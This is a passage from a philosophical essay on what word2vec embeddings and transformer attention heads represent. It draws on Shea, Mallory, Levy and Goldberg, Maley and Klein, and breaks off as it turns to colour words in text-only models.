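| open | 1 | 4 | −1.39 | −3.00 |
| the | 8 | 8 | 0 | −1.61 |

"The" is the most frequent context of "tea", but its PMI is zero because it is just as frequent around other words. If a pair never occurs at all, its PMI is minus infinity, and training would keep lowering its dot product forever.

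The value of *k* also affects what a dot product means. If the program draws one random context for each real one, a dot product of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as it would by chance, but if it draws five, the pair occurs five times as often as that. So you can't read the strength of an association off the vectors without knowing the task they were trained on.

### The relation that training uses

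This makes it fairly clear what the vectors represent during training. The vehicles are word vectors and context vectors, and the relevant relation between them is the dot product, which the model converts into a probability to tell real pairs from random ones. The dot product of the word vector for "tea" and the context vector for "drink" represents how much more often "tea" occurs near "drink" than it would by chance.

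The answer to both of Williams's questions is yes. The relation meets the test of causal sensitivity because changing a dot product changes the probability in the same way whichever words are involved. It meets the test of success relevance because the program does better at its task the closer the dot products come to PMI minus log *k*. Unlike the difference between the signals for two converging eyes, the dot product represents a relation between the things that the two vehicles stand for, a word and a context.

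A table of counts could do the same job without any such relation, since each cell would represent one pair independently of the others. But for the 189,533 words that Levy and Goldberg took from Wikipedia, the table would have about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors need about 380 million numbers, because each vector contributes to many thousands of pairs.

The saving reduces accuracy. With *k* = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that the loss was 31% worse than the best possible value when the vectors had 100 dimensions, and 7% worse when they had 1,000. On the structural account, some of the dot products are therefore false. If *k* is 1 and the vectors for "tea" and "open" have a dot product of 0, they represent the two words as occurring together as often as they would by chance. In the small text above, the words occur together only a quarter as often as that, so the program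 will give the pair a probability of one half instead of one fifth.

A word2vec embedding represents facts about words and their neighbours, not about things such as tea or doors. For example, the words "Gainesville" and "Florida" occur together partly because Gainesville is a city in Florida. But to explain the program's success by the city's location, we would have to add that people who write about a state often mention its cities. How often the two words occur together explains the success without that addition. In Shea's definition, the word "unmediated" rules out contents that need such an addition to explain the success.

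### Mallory's account

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (*Mind & Language*), Mallory similarly argues that the descriptive contents of word embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory uses a different argument, based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that a representation's content depends on its consumer, the mechanism whose job is to use it.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to separate two directions of content. When a grocery list does not match what is in the bag, the error is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the bag if it is a shopping list. An inventory is descriptive. It describes the condition that must hold for the consumer, guided by it in the usual way, to do its job as designed. A shopping list is directive, because its function is to guide the consumer to bring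 something about.

Some representations describe and instruct at once. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle books. A hen's food call brings her chicks to her, which does them good only if there is food there. So the call means both "here's food now" and "come here and eat". The chicks presumably act on the call directly, without combining a belief about the food with a desire to eat and inferring what to do. Millikan regards such signals as more primitive than pure descriptions and pure instructions, since an animal needs some capacity for inference to combine those two.

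Mallory classifies word embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations. If the consumer is the step that computes probabilities, the vector for "tea" has a descriptive side because that step does its job only if "tea" really does occur near "drink" more often than by chance. The vector also has a directive side because it directly makes the step give "drink" a high probability, with no separate stage that weighs a fact about the text against a goal. The parallel with the hen depends on treating the training program as a genuine consumer with a function of its own. One difficulty, which Mallory's talk addresses, is how far the designers' intentions settle the program's function. Word2vec's designers wanted vectors that would be useful in other programs, and estimating whether a pair was real was only a means to that.

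Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. The embedding for "tea" is about where "tea" occurs. Many embeddings share a feature, such as one direction in the space, to different degrees, so the feature can't be about "tea" in particular.

Mallory argues as well that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation. A representation is iconic in this sense if transforming it in a certain way corresponds to transforming its content in a certain way. The honeybee's dance fits, because turning the dance turns the direction it stands for. In word2vec, the rule follows from the mathematics of the dot product. Add any vector a to a word vector, and its dot product with each context changes by a fixed amount:

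(w + a) · c = w · c + a · c

Because the dot products are logarithms, adding a · c to one of them multiplies the association it represents by e^(a · c). If a · c is 0.69 for the context "dress", then adding a to any word's vector doubles the represented association between that word and "dress", even if the word rarely appeared in the training text.

This is a weaker claim than that relations between word vectors represent relations between words. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory agrees with Shea that for those relations to represent anything, some computation would have to compare the vectors, just as bees would have to compare dances.

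### Does anything compare two words?

Word2vec training compares word vectors with context vectors and never computes a dot product or a distance between two word vectors. Levy and Goldberg thought it intuitive that words in similar contexts should get similar vectors, but they knew of no formal proof that training maximizes the dot products between the vectors of similar words.

The loss does not fully determine how close words are to each other. Suppose three word vectors are (1, 1) for "tea", (2, 1) for "coffee" and (1, 3) for "door". The angle between "tea" and "coffee" is 18 degrees and the angle between "tea" and "door" is 27 degrees, so "tea" is closer to "coffee". If we multiply the second number in every word vector by 4 and divide the second number in every context vector by 4, every dot product between a word and a context stays the same. Every probability therefore stays the same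 too, and the program performs its task equally well. But the angle from "tea" is now 13 degrees for "coffee" and 9 degrees for "door", so "tea" is closer to "door".

Levy and Goldberg built word vectors without training, by applying singular value decomposition to a table of associations between words and contexts. This method finds the main directions in the table and a strength for each. The strengths can go entirely into the word vectors or be split evenly between the word vectors and the context vectors. Both choices give the same dot products between words and contexts, but the even split produced word vectors that did much better on tests of meaning. Levy and Goldberg had no theoretical explanation for the difference. Word2vec's training also treats the two sets of vectors alike, which may be part of why its word vectors are so useful.

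So nearness between two word vectors fails the test of causal sensitivity, at least in standard word2vec, but it is still a valuable by-product. Levy and Goldberg point out that a program that treats words as unrelated symbols can't infer anything about "hamburger" from the fact that "pizza" goes with "eat". If the two words have similar vectors, whatever the program learns about the contexts of one will roughly hold for the other. The order among the bees' dances is useful in the same way, although no bee compares two dances.

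*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a slightly modified version of word2vec in which each word has just one vector, used both as a word and as a context. In this version, training does compare the vectors of two words. Stretching the space would therefore change the dot products, and only rotations and reflections preserve all of them. But a large dot product still represents two words as occurring near each other, like "tea" and "drink", rather than as being alike.

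### King, man, woman, queen

A separate test program, not training, subtracts "man" from "king". It adds and subtracts three word vectors, then searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector is closest to the result. Karkada and colleagues stress that the training objective does not explicitly promote the ability to complete analogies. Levy and Goldberg used a variant of the test that multiplies and divides similarities. Their search also excludes the three words in the question, so "king" can't be the answer to a question that contains it.

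The regularity of these differences is puzzling if nothing in training uses them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a model in which each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine. The model's central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others.

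Suppose, with made-up numbers, that being royal multiplies a word's association with the context "tiara" by 4 and not being royal halves it, and that being feminine multiplies it by 4 and being masculine halves it. Then "queen" occurs near "tiara" 16 times as often as by chance, "king" and "woman" twice as often, and "man" a quarter as often. In logarithms to base 2, these are 4, 1, 1 and −2. King minus man plus woman is 1 − (−2) + 1 = 4, which is the value for "queen". Without the logarithms, the sum is 2 − ¼ + 2 = 3.75 instead of 16. The arithmetic works because word2vec's target is a logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

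The model also explains a stranger finding from 2020, when Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed from a body of text all direct co-occurrences of the words paired in analogies, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues blanked out such pairs in a table of co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and lost very little accuracy. In a version of their model with eight attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 cells, and removing every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of those cells. The difference between "king" and "queen" comes from how each relates to all the other words, as we should expect if embeddings represent facts about contexts. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a big simplification, which does not handle words with several meanings, for instance.

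The test program, however, does use differences between word vectors, and its designers built it to complete analogies. If we treat word2vec and the test program as one system, the differences have a consumer and a task, and they can represent relations between words that they did not represent during training. The same goes for any search engine that ranks words by the angle between their vectors. Engineers usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors, so the two can no longer be compared as they were in training, and any content that depends on comparing vectors has to come from the new use. This does not settle whether transformers do such vector addition themselves.

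Fitting the training objective better does not guarantee better results on analogies. Levy and Goldberg made a table of PMI minus log *k* with the negative values set to zero, and its loss was within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the best possible value. Word2vec's trained vectors with 1,000 dimensions missed that value by 6 to 7%. But on about 7,000 grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the table never got more than 47% right, while word2vec got up to 63%. On a mixed set of analogies, the table did slightly better. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec does well on grammar because its training gives more weight to frequent pairs, and grammatical analogies depend on common context words such as "the" and "will".

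The analogy score measures whether the right word is the nearest, not how accurate the difference between word vectors is. Karkada and colleagues note that as an embedding gains dimensions, Japan + Paris − France can land further from "Tokyo" and still count as correct, because the other words have moved away too.

Psychologists and social scientists now treat distances between embeddings as measurements of what words mean to the people who wrote the text, and they face a version of the same problem. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, warns that an embedding can work well in a prediction system and still be a poor scientific instrument, since researchers mostly train and judge embeddings for prediction and retrieval.

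### How the geometry develops

Levy and Goldberg's result assumes vectors with enough dimensions to match the PMI values exactly. Karkada and colleagues point out that real embeddings never have that many. Training doesn't find the closest available match, measured by squared error, either. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, vectors fitted to PMI in this way solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The fitted vectors do poorly because PMI approaches minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever occur, so minimizing squared error mostly matches those pairs at the expense of others.

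Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation and solved it exactly. In the simplest case, if a pair occurs *r* times as often as by chance, the target for its dot product is

2 (r − 1) / (r + 1)

For "tea" and "drink" in the small table above, *r* is 1.75 and the target is 0.55, almost the same as the PMI of 0.56. For "tea" and "open", the target is −1.2 and the PMI is −1.39. For a pair that never occurs, the target is −2, while the PMI would be minus infinity. Vectors trained on this loss got 65.1% of the analogies right.

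In the exact solution, an embedding learns one direction at a time, strongest first. Each direction stays near zero, grows quickly and then levels off, and a direction twice as strong appears in roughly half the time. This continues until the embedding runs out of dimensions. Stopping training early therefore leaves out the weaker directions, just as using fewer dimensions does. The theory requires very small starting values and one vector per word, but ordinary word2vec vectors developed in much the same way in the experiments.

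The first three directions in the Wikipedia embeddings had to do with biography, government and geography. The words closest to the first included "jones", "david" and "michael", and those closest to the second included "government" and "council". By around the hundredth direction, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme.

This helps explain Mallory's distinction between embeddings and features. A dot product is a sum with one term for each direction, so each direction contributes to the probability that training uses. When a word and a context are both far along the biography direction, that direction's term raises the probability. The feature's content is then something like "occurs in the kind of context where people's names occur". "Biography" is a convenient label a researcher chose after looking at the nearest words.

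Differences between words also lie along these directions. Karkada and colleagues found that the average difference between the words in pairs such as "went" and "going" lies mostly along a few strong directions, several of which relate to history or change over time. Weaker directions add more noise than signal. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a related approach to the task that language models train on, where concepts also emerge as the main directions in the statistics of the text.

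### Changing what counts as a context

In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg kept the training method but changed a word's contexts from the words around it to the words directly linked to it by grammar, each labelled with the type of link. They found these links with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", the contexts of "discovers" become "scientist" as its subject, "star" as its object and "telescope" as what comes after "with". "Australian" is no longer a context because it describes the scientist, and "telescope" is now included although it was outside the two-word window.

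They trained 300-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia with both kinds of context and listed the closest words to some examples.

| Word | Window of five words on each side | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, Hallows, Half-Blood, Malfoy, Snape | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |
| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |
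| dancing | singing, dance, dances, dancers, tap-dancing | singing, rapping, breakdancing, miming, busking |

When word2vec learns from windows of nearby words, the neighbours of Hogwarts come from the Harry Potter books, but when it learns from grammatical contexts, they are mostly other schools and colleges, several of them fictional. Florida's neighbours change from places inside it to other states. The neighbours of some words hardly change, and Batman is close to other superheroes with either kind of context.

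Levy and Goldberg checked the pattern on a set of word pairs that people had labeled as similar or merely related. When the task was to rank the similar pairs first, the grammatical contexts did best, followed by a window of two words and then a window of five. When the task was to rank the related pairs first, the five-word window did best and the grammatical contexts did worst.

On the structural account, a change of task should have this effect. The vehicles are still vectors, and the program still compares them by dot product and turns the result into a probability. But it has to recognize different pairs, so a different fact makes it succeed. In the first case, a dot product represents how strongly two words tend to appear close together, and in the second, how strongly a word tends to play a certain grammatical role alongside another.

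The lists of neighbours show this only indirectly, since training never compares "Florida" with "Texas". Levy and Goldberg also kept the context vectors and looked up which contexts had the largest dot products with each word. With grammatical contexts, the top ones for "Hogwarts" came from phrases such as "students at" and "educated at", and those for "Turing" came from phrases such as "Turing machine", "Turing test" and "Turing's theorem". Training also used the dot products between words and contexts, so these lists are a better guide to what the vectors represented during training.

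A change that improves the vectors for one task can also make them worse for another. Vectors trained on grammatical contexts were better at identifying similar words, but Levy and Goldberg found that they did much worse on analogies.

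## What attention heads add

Word2vec gives "bank" one vector for both the side of a river and a business that lends money, so the vector can't represent which one a particular sentence is about. In a transformer, attention heads modify a word's static vector to suit the surrounding text.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced multi-head attention in 2017. The basic version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.

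### How a head changes the vector for "bank"

A head has three matrices, or tables of numbers, set during training. It multiplies the vector x at each position by each matrix to produce three new vectors called the query, the key and the value.

q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position *j* it can attend to, and divides each result by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in the query.

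score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A dot product is a sum of *d* terms, so it tends to grow with *d*, and the division offsets this. In BERT, each of the 12 heads has queries of 64 numbers, so the head divides by 8. The head then uses softmax, the same function that turns a model's final scores into probabilities, to turn its scores into weights that add up to 1.

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (sum of e^score(i, m) over all available positions m)

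Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The model combines the outputs of all the heads in the layer and adds the result to the vector at position *i*. In models that predict the next token, the head can use value vectors only from position *i* and earlier positions.

Here is an example with made-up embeddings of three numbers. The first number is high for words that occur in descriptions of landscapes, the second for words that occur in writing about money, and the third for words with two unrelated meanings. Let "river" be (2, 0, 0), "loan" (0, 2, 0) and "bank" (1, 1, 1). If we call the three numbers a, b and c, suppose training has produced a head with these rules:

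q = (2c, 2c), k = (a − c, b − c), v = (a, b, 0)

| Word | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| loan | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| bank | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Suppose "bank" comes after "river". The dot product of the query for "bank" with the key for "river" is 4, and with its own key it is 0. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.83 and 0. Since e^2.83 is about 16.9 and e^0 is 1, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06. The head's output is

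0.94 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.06 × (1, 1, 0) = (1.94, 0.06, 0)

and the vector for "bank" becomes (2.94, 1.06, 1). After "loan", the same steps give (1.06, 2.94, 1). The two occurrences of "bank" started with identical vectors and now have different ones.

The difference affects what the model predicts. Suppose the output vector is (1, 0, 0) for "erosion" and (0, 1, 0) for "manager". Without the head, both words get a score of 1 after "bank" and are equally probable. With it, "erosion" is between six and seven times as probable as "manager" after "river bank", and the reverse is true if the earlier word is "loan".

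The example leaves out word order. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, attention has no built-in way to represent word order, so the model adds a vector for each token's position to its static embedding before the first layer. Real heads also rarely follow rules this simple, and the numbers in real embeddings are unlabeled.

### What the static vector already holds

How much of a word's meaning is in its static vector, and how much does the model add from context? Philosophers of language have long debated a similar question about people. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" is then true on some occasions but not others. Contextualists conclude that words in general contribute different things on different occasions. Meaning eliminativists go further and say that people store no fixed word meanings, but use memories and general knowledge to work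 out what a word means each time it is used.

A transformer would fit the eliminativist picture if the layers above its static vectors supplied all the meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They sorted the static vectors of all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters with k-means, which puts each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest.

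The two researchers set aside 74 clusters that contained only symbols and pieces of words, or just a few tokens. Some of the rest followed spelling or grammar, such as verbs ending in "-ing", but they judged that 67 were clearly grouped by meaning, including clusters for body parts, time zones, family members and North American sports teams.

Since people can see themes in almost any list, Grindrod and Grindrod also compared the clusters with published word ratings. One cluster has "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible" near its centre. Of its 340 words rated for pleasantness, 79% fall in the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words in the vocabulary. The researchers drew 100,000 random sets of 340 words, and none had a distribution nearly as improbable. By this test, 60 of the 200 clusters were sensitive to how concrete words are, 36 to the age at which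 people learn them and 27 to pleasantness. Only 9 were sensitive to iconicity, the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, and the researchers suspect that some of those reflect word length instead.

These results make the placeholder view very hard to maintain, but they don't show what the static vectors represent. Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster may follow another property that correlates with the one they tested. For example, the cluster of medical terms was sensitive to how taboo words are. The clusters also depend on straight-line distances between static vectors, which no head computes. So, like a probe, the study shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

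Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, examines how a single static vector represents a word with unrelated meanings, such as "rock". In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop", "punk" and "metal", so its vector seems to lie between geology and music. Philosophers often say that people store two separate entries for such a word, but they treat "book", which can mean an object or a text, differently because its senses are related. A transformer handles both kinds of word in the same way, by starting from one vector and modifying it.

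Grindrod concludes that transformers combine elements of two views that philosophers have usually treated as rivals. Each token has a standing meaning, as opponents of radical contextualism say, but the model almost always modifies it, as contextualists would expect. This conclusion depends on Grindrod's explicit assumption that transformers interpret sentences and that their contextual vectors are the interpretations. On the structural account, that assumption needs separate support.

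Some evidence about contextual vectors comes from measuring how similar they are. Grindrod cites a 2020 study in which Sathvik Nair and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word. Senses that people judged to be unrelated tended to be further apart. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model. Subtracting an average from a sentence's vector strongly affected how similar it was to the matching sentences. Neither result shows which of these similarities either model's processing depends on.

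### An operation that compares vectors

In *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), Mallory argues that attention heads are powerful because they make information in the relations between vectors available for use. A head compares "river" with "bank" as words, which word2vec's training never does, and what the head adds to the vector for "bank" depends on the result.

A head passes Williams's test of causal sensitivity. If a score rises by 1, the ratio of its weight to every other weight grows by a factor of e, whichever words are involved. Whether a head also passes the test of success relevance depends on the head. In the example above, the model predicts better because "bank" has a high score with a word that indicates the topic. If the head gave most of its weight to "the" instead, the advantage would disappear. In a real model, it takes an experiment to find out whether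 a closer match between a head's scores and some relation among the words improves the predictions.

The relation is strictly the dot product of a query and a key, which depends partly on their lengths, although Mallory describes it as the distance between activations.

Mallory counts directions in the embedding space as vehicles, along with relations inside heads, and holds that the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, also carry content. In the example, the first number in the new vector for "bank" can represent a landscape context without any comparison between vectors, which makes its content correlational. The score between "bank" and "river" is a different vehicle, which could represent that the earlier word indicates what the later one means.

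Mallory also distinguishes several formats. Some tokenization methods are purely nominal, meaning that no relation among the vehicles matches anything about their contents. For instance, if a model numbers its tokens arbitrarily, tokens 500 and 501 need not have anything in common. Other vehicles have an analogue format, in which similar vehicles have similar contents. A structural format also requires that some computation use the relations among the vehicles. Mallory compares this mixture with natural languages, which use words to refer to things, sentences to state how things are, and other devices to mark questions or commands.

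### Do recurrent networks lack such an operation?

Mallory's contrast is with recurrent networks, which keep only one vector for the text so far, called the hidden state. A simple recurrent network updates its state h with each new word x by

new h = tanh(A h + B x)

where A and B are learned matrices and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. When "bank" arrives, the vector for "river" no longer exists separately, because the network has already mixed it into the state. The update also adds the state and the new word together without multiplying one by the other, as a dot product would.

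But many recurrent networks do multiply. The best known is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 to help networks keep information over long sequences. An LSTM uses the current word and the hidden state to compute gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies its stored numbers by these gates, so a gate near 0 erases or blocks a number and a gate near 1 lets it through.

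The gates can therefore do the multiplications in a dot product, and the network's next matrix can add up the results. For small inputs, the function that produces the gates, σ(u), is close to ½ + u/4. So if the inputs to the gates are the vector u and the stored numbers are the vector s, then

σ(u₁)s₁ + σ(u₂)s₂ + … ≈ ½ (s₁ + s₂ + …) + ¼ (u · s)

When an LSTM multiplies each entry of its state s by a sigmoid gate σ(uᵢ), and the entries of u are small, the products add up to about half the sum of the entries of s plus a quarter of the dot product u · s. For u = (0.4, −0.2) and s = (2, 1), the exact sum is 1.648 and the approximation gives 1.65. The network can subtract half the sum of the entries of s, which leaves roughly a quarter of the dot product. If u comes from "bank" and s still holds the vector for "river", the LSTM has compared the two words.

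So recurrent networks could, in principle, relate embeddings too. Gated networks have the necessary operations, and training could combine them in this way. Even a simple recurrent network can approximate multiplication over several steps, because tanh is curved.

Mallory's claim is still true in a weaker form: the design of a recurrent network such as an LSTM makes relations between words much harder to use than a transformer's does. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position and applies the same comparison to all the pairs. To compare "bank" with each of ten earlier words, a recurrent network would have to keep ten vectors apart inside a state of fixed size. It may also find an easier way to do the task. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, it could store "plural" in one number until the verb is due. That number would have correlational content, and the network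 would not need to compare any words. We would need to look at what a particular LSTM learned to know which contents it has.

### Is the relation there before the head uses it?

Shea requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how later processing responds to them. This is a difficulty for attention because a head never takes the dot product of two embeddings directly. It first multiplies them by matrices that training has shaped for this purpose. If we combine the query and key matrices into one matrix M, the score is

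score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d

In the example, the ordinary dot product of "bank" with itself is 3, and with "river" it is 2. With "bank" as the query, the head's scores before division by √2 are instead 0 for "bank" and 4 for "river". The relation isn't symmetric, since the score is 0 with "river" as the query and "bank" as the key. Another head with different matrices could respond to another relation between the same embeddings.

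Suppose the relation between "bank" and "river" is "gets a high score from this head". This looks like the kind of relation Shea rules out, because the processing defines it. It is also suspiciously easy to obtain. If none of the embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, a head with queries of 64 numbers and the right M can produce any table of scores for up to 64 tokens. Newman's problem seems to arise here too, and the head might just be a look-up table. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) compares attention to a key-value store, a database that returns the entry filed under a given key.

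The best reply is that the vehicles are the queries and keys, not the embeddings. The network computes these vectors, and their dot product is then fixed whether or not anything later uses it, like the delay between two place cells. On this view, the matrices help produce the vehicles but do not define the relation between them. The queries and keys took shape while the head was learning to use them, but Shea allows a relation and its use to develop together.

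A critic could answer that a look-up table can also take this form. If each token's key has a 1 in that token's own position and 0 everywhere else, and each token's query is its row of the table, then the dot product of a query and a key is the table's entry for that pair. The dot product is still a real relation between two vectors, but computing it is equivalent to looking up a stored answer.

An attention head can score every pair of tokens separately only if its queries and keys are long enough. The tokens in the smallest GPT-2's vocabulary form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Each head's query and key matrices contain 98,304 numbers, and the embeddings, which all the heads share, contain about 39 million. These are too few to store a separate score for every pair, so if a head scores most pairs usefully, it must use features that many tokens share.

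Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, give some evidence that heads work this way. They split the query-key space into low-dimensional parts and found that attention scores are high when features in a query and a key align within these parts. In large language models, some parts related to semantic categories and others to binding, which is keeping track of what goes with what. We can therefore describe the relation as a match in certain features, without mentioning how the head responds to it.

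For heads like these, the reply succeeds, and the dot product of a query and a key meets Shea's requirement. It is less clear that the relation between the original embeddings does, because only the head's matrices distinguish it from endless other relations. A further experiment could give a head two words that never occurred together in training. A head that works through shared features should still score the pair correctly, while one that relies on a stored table would have no entry for it.

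The reply also does not cover similarity between two keys. The angles between keys, like those between word2vec's word vectors, could change while every score stayed the same, so a cluster of similar keys is not by itself evidence that their similarity represents anything.

The vehicles are a query at one position and a key at another, and the relevant relation between them is their dot product. The softmax step and the weighted sum use this dot product in the task of predicting a token. What the scores represent varies from head to head. One head's scores might represent that a noun is the subject of a verb, while the scores of a head that compares counts might represent that two counts are close.

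### Is a map just a complicated thermometer?

Maley (2026) disputes Mallory's distinction between analogue and structural formats, arguing in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that they are the same thing. In a liquid thermometer, a taller column represents a higher temperature. A digital thermometer also represents temperature, but as Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation*, the pattern "74" differs from the pattern "73" without being greater than it. A liquid thermometer varies along one dimension. A grey photograph varies along more, because positions in the photograph match positions in the scene, and the shade at each point matches the amount of light. Maley thinks that maps work the same way and that analog representation accounts for all of structural representation.

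Maley rules out trivial correspondences by requiring the natural order of magnitudes, in which 5 cm is less than 12 cm, rather than one invented to fit the pairing. Shea instead restricts the relation to one the system uses.

Part of the dispute is about how to define the two formats mathematically. Mallory's paper defined both by an isomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure and pairs items one to one. Maley objects that this is too strict. A column that can stop only at whole centimetres from 0 to 100 has 101 possible heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 °C and 100 °C. A homomorphism also preserves structure but lets several items map to one, so many temperatures can share a height. Mallory accepts this for a slightly different reason. A system may have two vehicles with the same content, which a one-to-one mapping would needlessly forbid. For example, RoBERTa's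 vocabulary has several entries for "dog" that differ in capitalization or in whether a space comes first.

But Mallory keeps the distinction between the formats, and separates the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those the system's operations are sensitive to. We can always add dimensions of the first kind without adding any of the second. In the example above, every embedding has three numbers, but the head's queries depend on only the third.

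Maley and Shea are partly answering different questions. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation and classifies existing representations. By that standard, word2vec's vectors would presumably count as structural as long as similar vectors stand for similar contexts, and attention would add nothing of a new kind. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* also raises the concern that Shea's stricter usage may be at odds with how the mind sciences mostly talk about representation. However, to explain why a network succeeds, we need to know whether anything uses the relation, and only Shea's usage makes that distinction.

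### Lists, trees and the order of words

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, doubts that transformers have formats as rich as the ones people use for language. Klein identifies a format by what you can do to it and what stays the same when you do. A set has no order, a list has exactly one, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Klein believes cognitive science has shown that human language needs something richer than a list, and argues that a transformer's residual stream is "at best" a list.

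The argument starts with models like BERT, in which every position can draw on every other. Without position vectors, reordering the input of such a model reorders its output in the same way. If it continued "cats eat fish and" with "rats", it would also continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats". Klein infers that the basic format is like a bag of Scrabble tiles, and that the model represents word order only by adding it to the content of each vector.

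In models like GPT, later positions can't affect earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but only the later words show which. The vector at "fish" has to be the same in both, so the model can't go back and attach it to a different part of a syntax tree. Klein concludes that these models have no structure beyond the order of their positions, and that they imitate a body of text without using language as we do.

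Klein calls the paper a draft and is "not entirely happy with it", but is still committed to the general argument. Klein allows that a model could build a tree if each later position carried the whole structure built so far, but sees no obvious mechanism for this.

Attention looks like at least part of such a mechanism. At "giant", a head can read the vector above "fish" and write into the current vector that "fish" was a noun. The model doesn't need to change the earlier vector, because it makes its next prediction from the current one. It is harder to say whether a single vector can hold the structure of a long sentence, and Klein is right that longer texts demand more.

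A head's weights also form a graph, which has more structure than a list. For a text of ten tokens, a head in a GPT model computes 55 weights, one for each pair of positions it can link, including each position paired with itself. Klein writes that the operations set up no "privileged relationship" between particular vectors, and a head does apply one rule to every pair. But the resulting weights are larger for some pairs than for others, depending on what the vectors contain. Klein's argument leaves the weights out because it concerns only the residual stream, which receives the head's output but not its weights. Mallory counts relations inside heads as vehicles, so the two disagree partly about where in the network to look for a format.

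To answer Klein, we would need evidence that the model's processing treats its vectors as parts of a structure. Recovering grammatical trees from the vectors, as Christopher Manning and colleagues did with BERT in 2020, isn't enough. Klein points out that a picture of a graph contains the same information as the graph but doesn't support the same operations.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this. It tested models on patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. For each of three types of head, the study selected the ten heads that scored highest on a measure of causal effect. In two of the types, the heads' outputs mostly resembled abstract variables. They depended more on an item's role in the pattern than on which word it was, though they kept some information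 about the word. The third type's outputs resembled particular words.

A row of variables is still a list in Klein's sense, so this doesn't show that transformers build trees. But a word has the role A or B only because of which other words it matches, and a static embedding can't represent that role because it is the same in every text.

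## Colours and cities inside text-only models

Word2vec's vectors represent facts about words, and an attention head relates one word in a text to another. Some researchers make the bolder claim that language models trained only on text also represent the colours and cities that words stand for. Their evidence is that the models' activations are arranged like colours in human vision, or like cities on the globe. These matches exist, but it is less clear that the models use them.

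### The octopus argument

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In Williams's retelling, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with the kind of signals the other would have sent. Its replies may look sensible, but Bender and Koller think the octopus has no idea what "coconut" means, because it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal with one.

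They asked whether the octopus understands English. Williams asks whether anything inside such a system represents things other than text, which raises the same difficulty. The argument is strongest if a state can represent coconuts only through a causal link to coconuts. A text-only model has an indirect link, since people sometimes write "coconut" because they can see one. But Williams points out that people also talk about things that are absent, in the future or made up, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

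Structural accounts offer another route, since relations inside a system can match relations among things that the system has never been near.

### Colour words and colour vision

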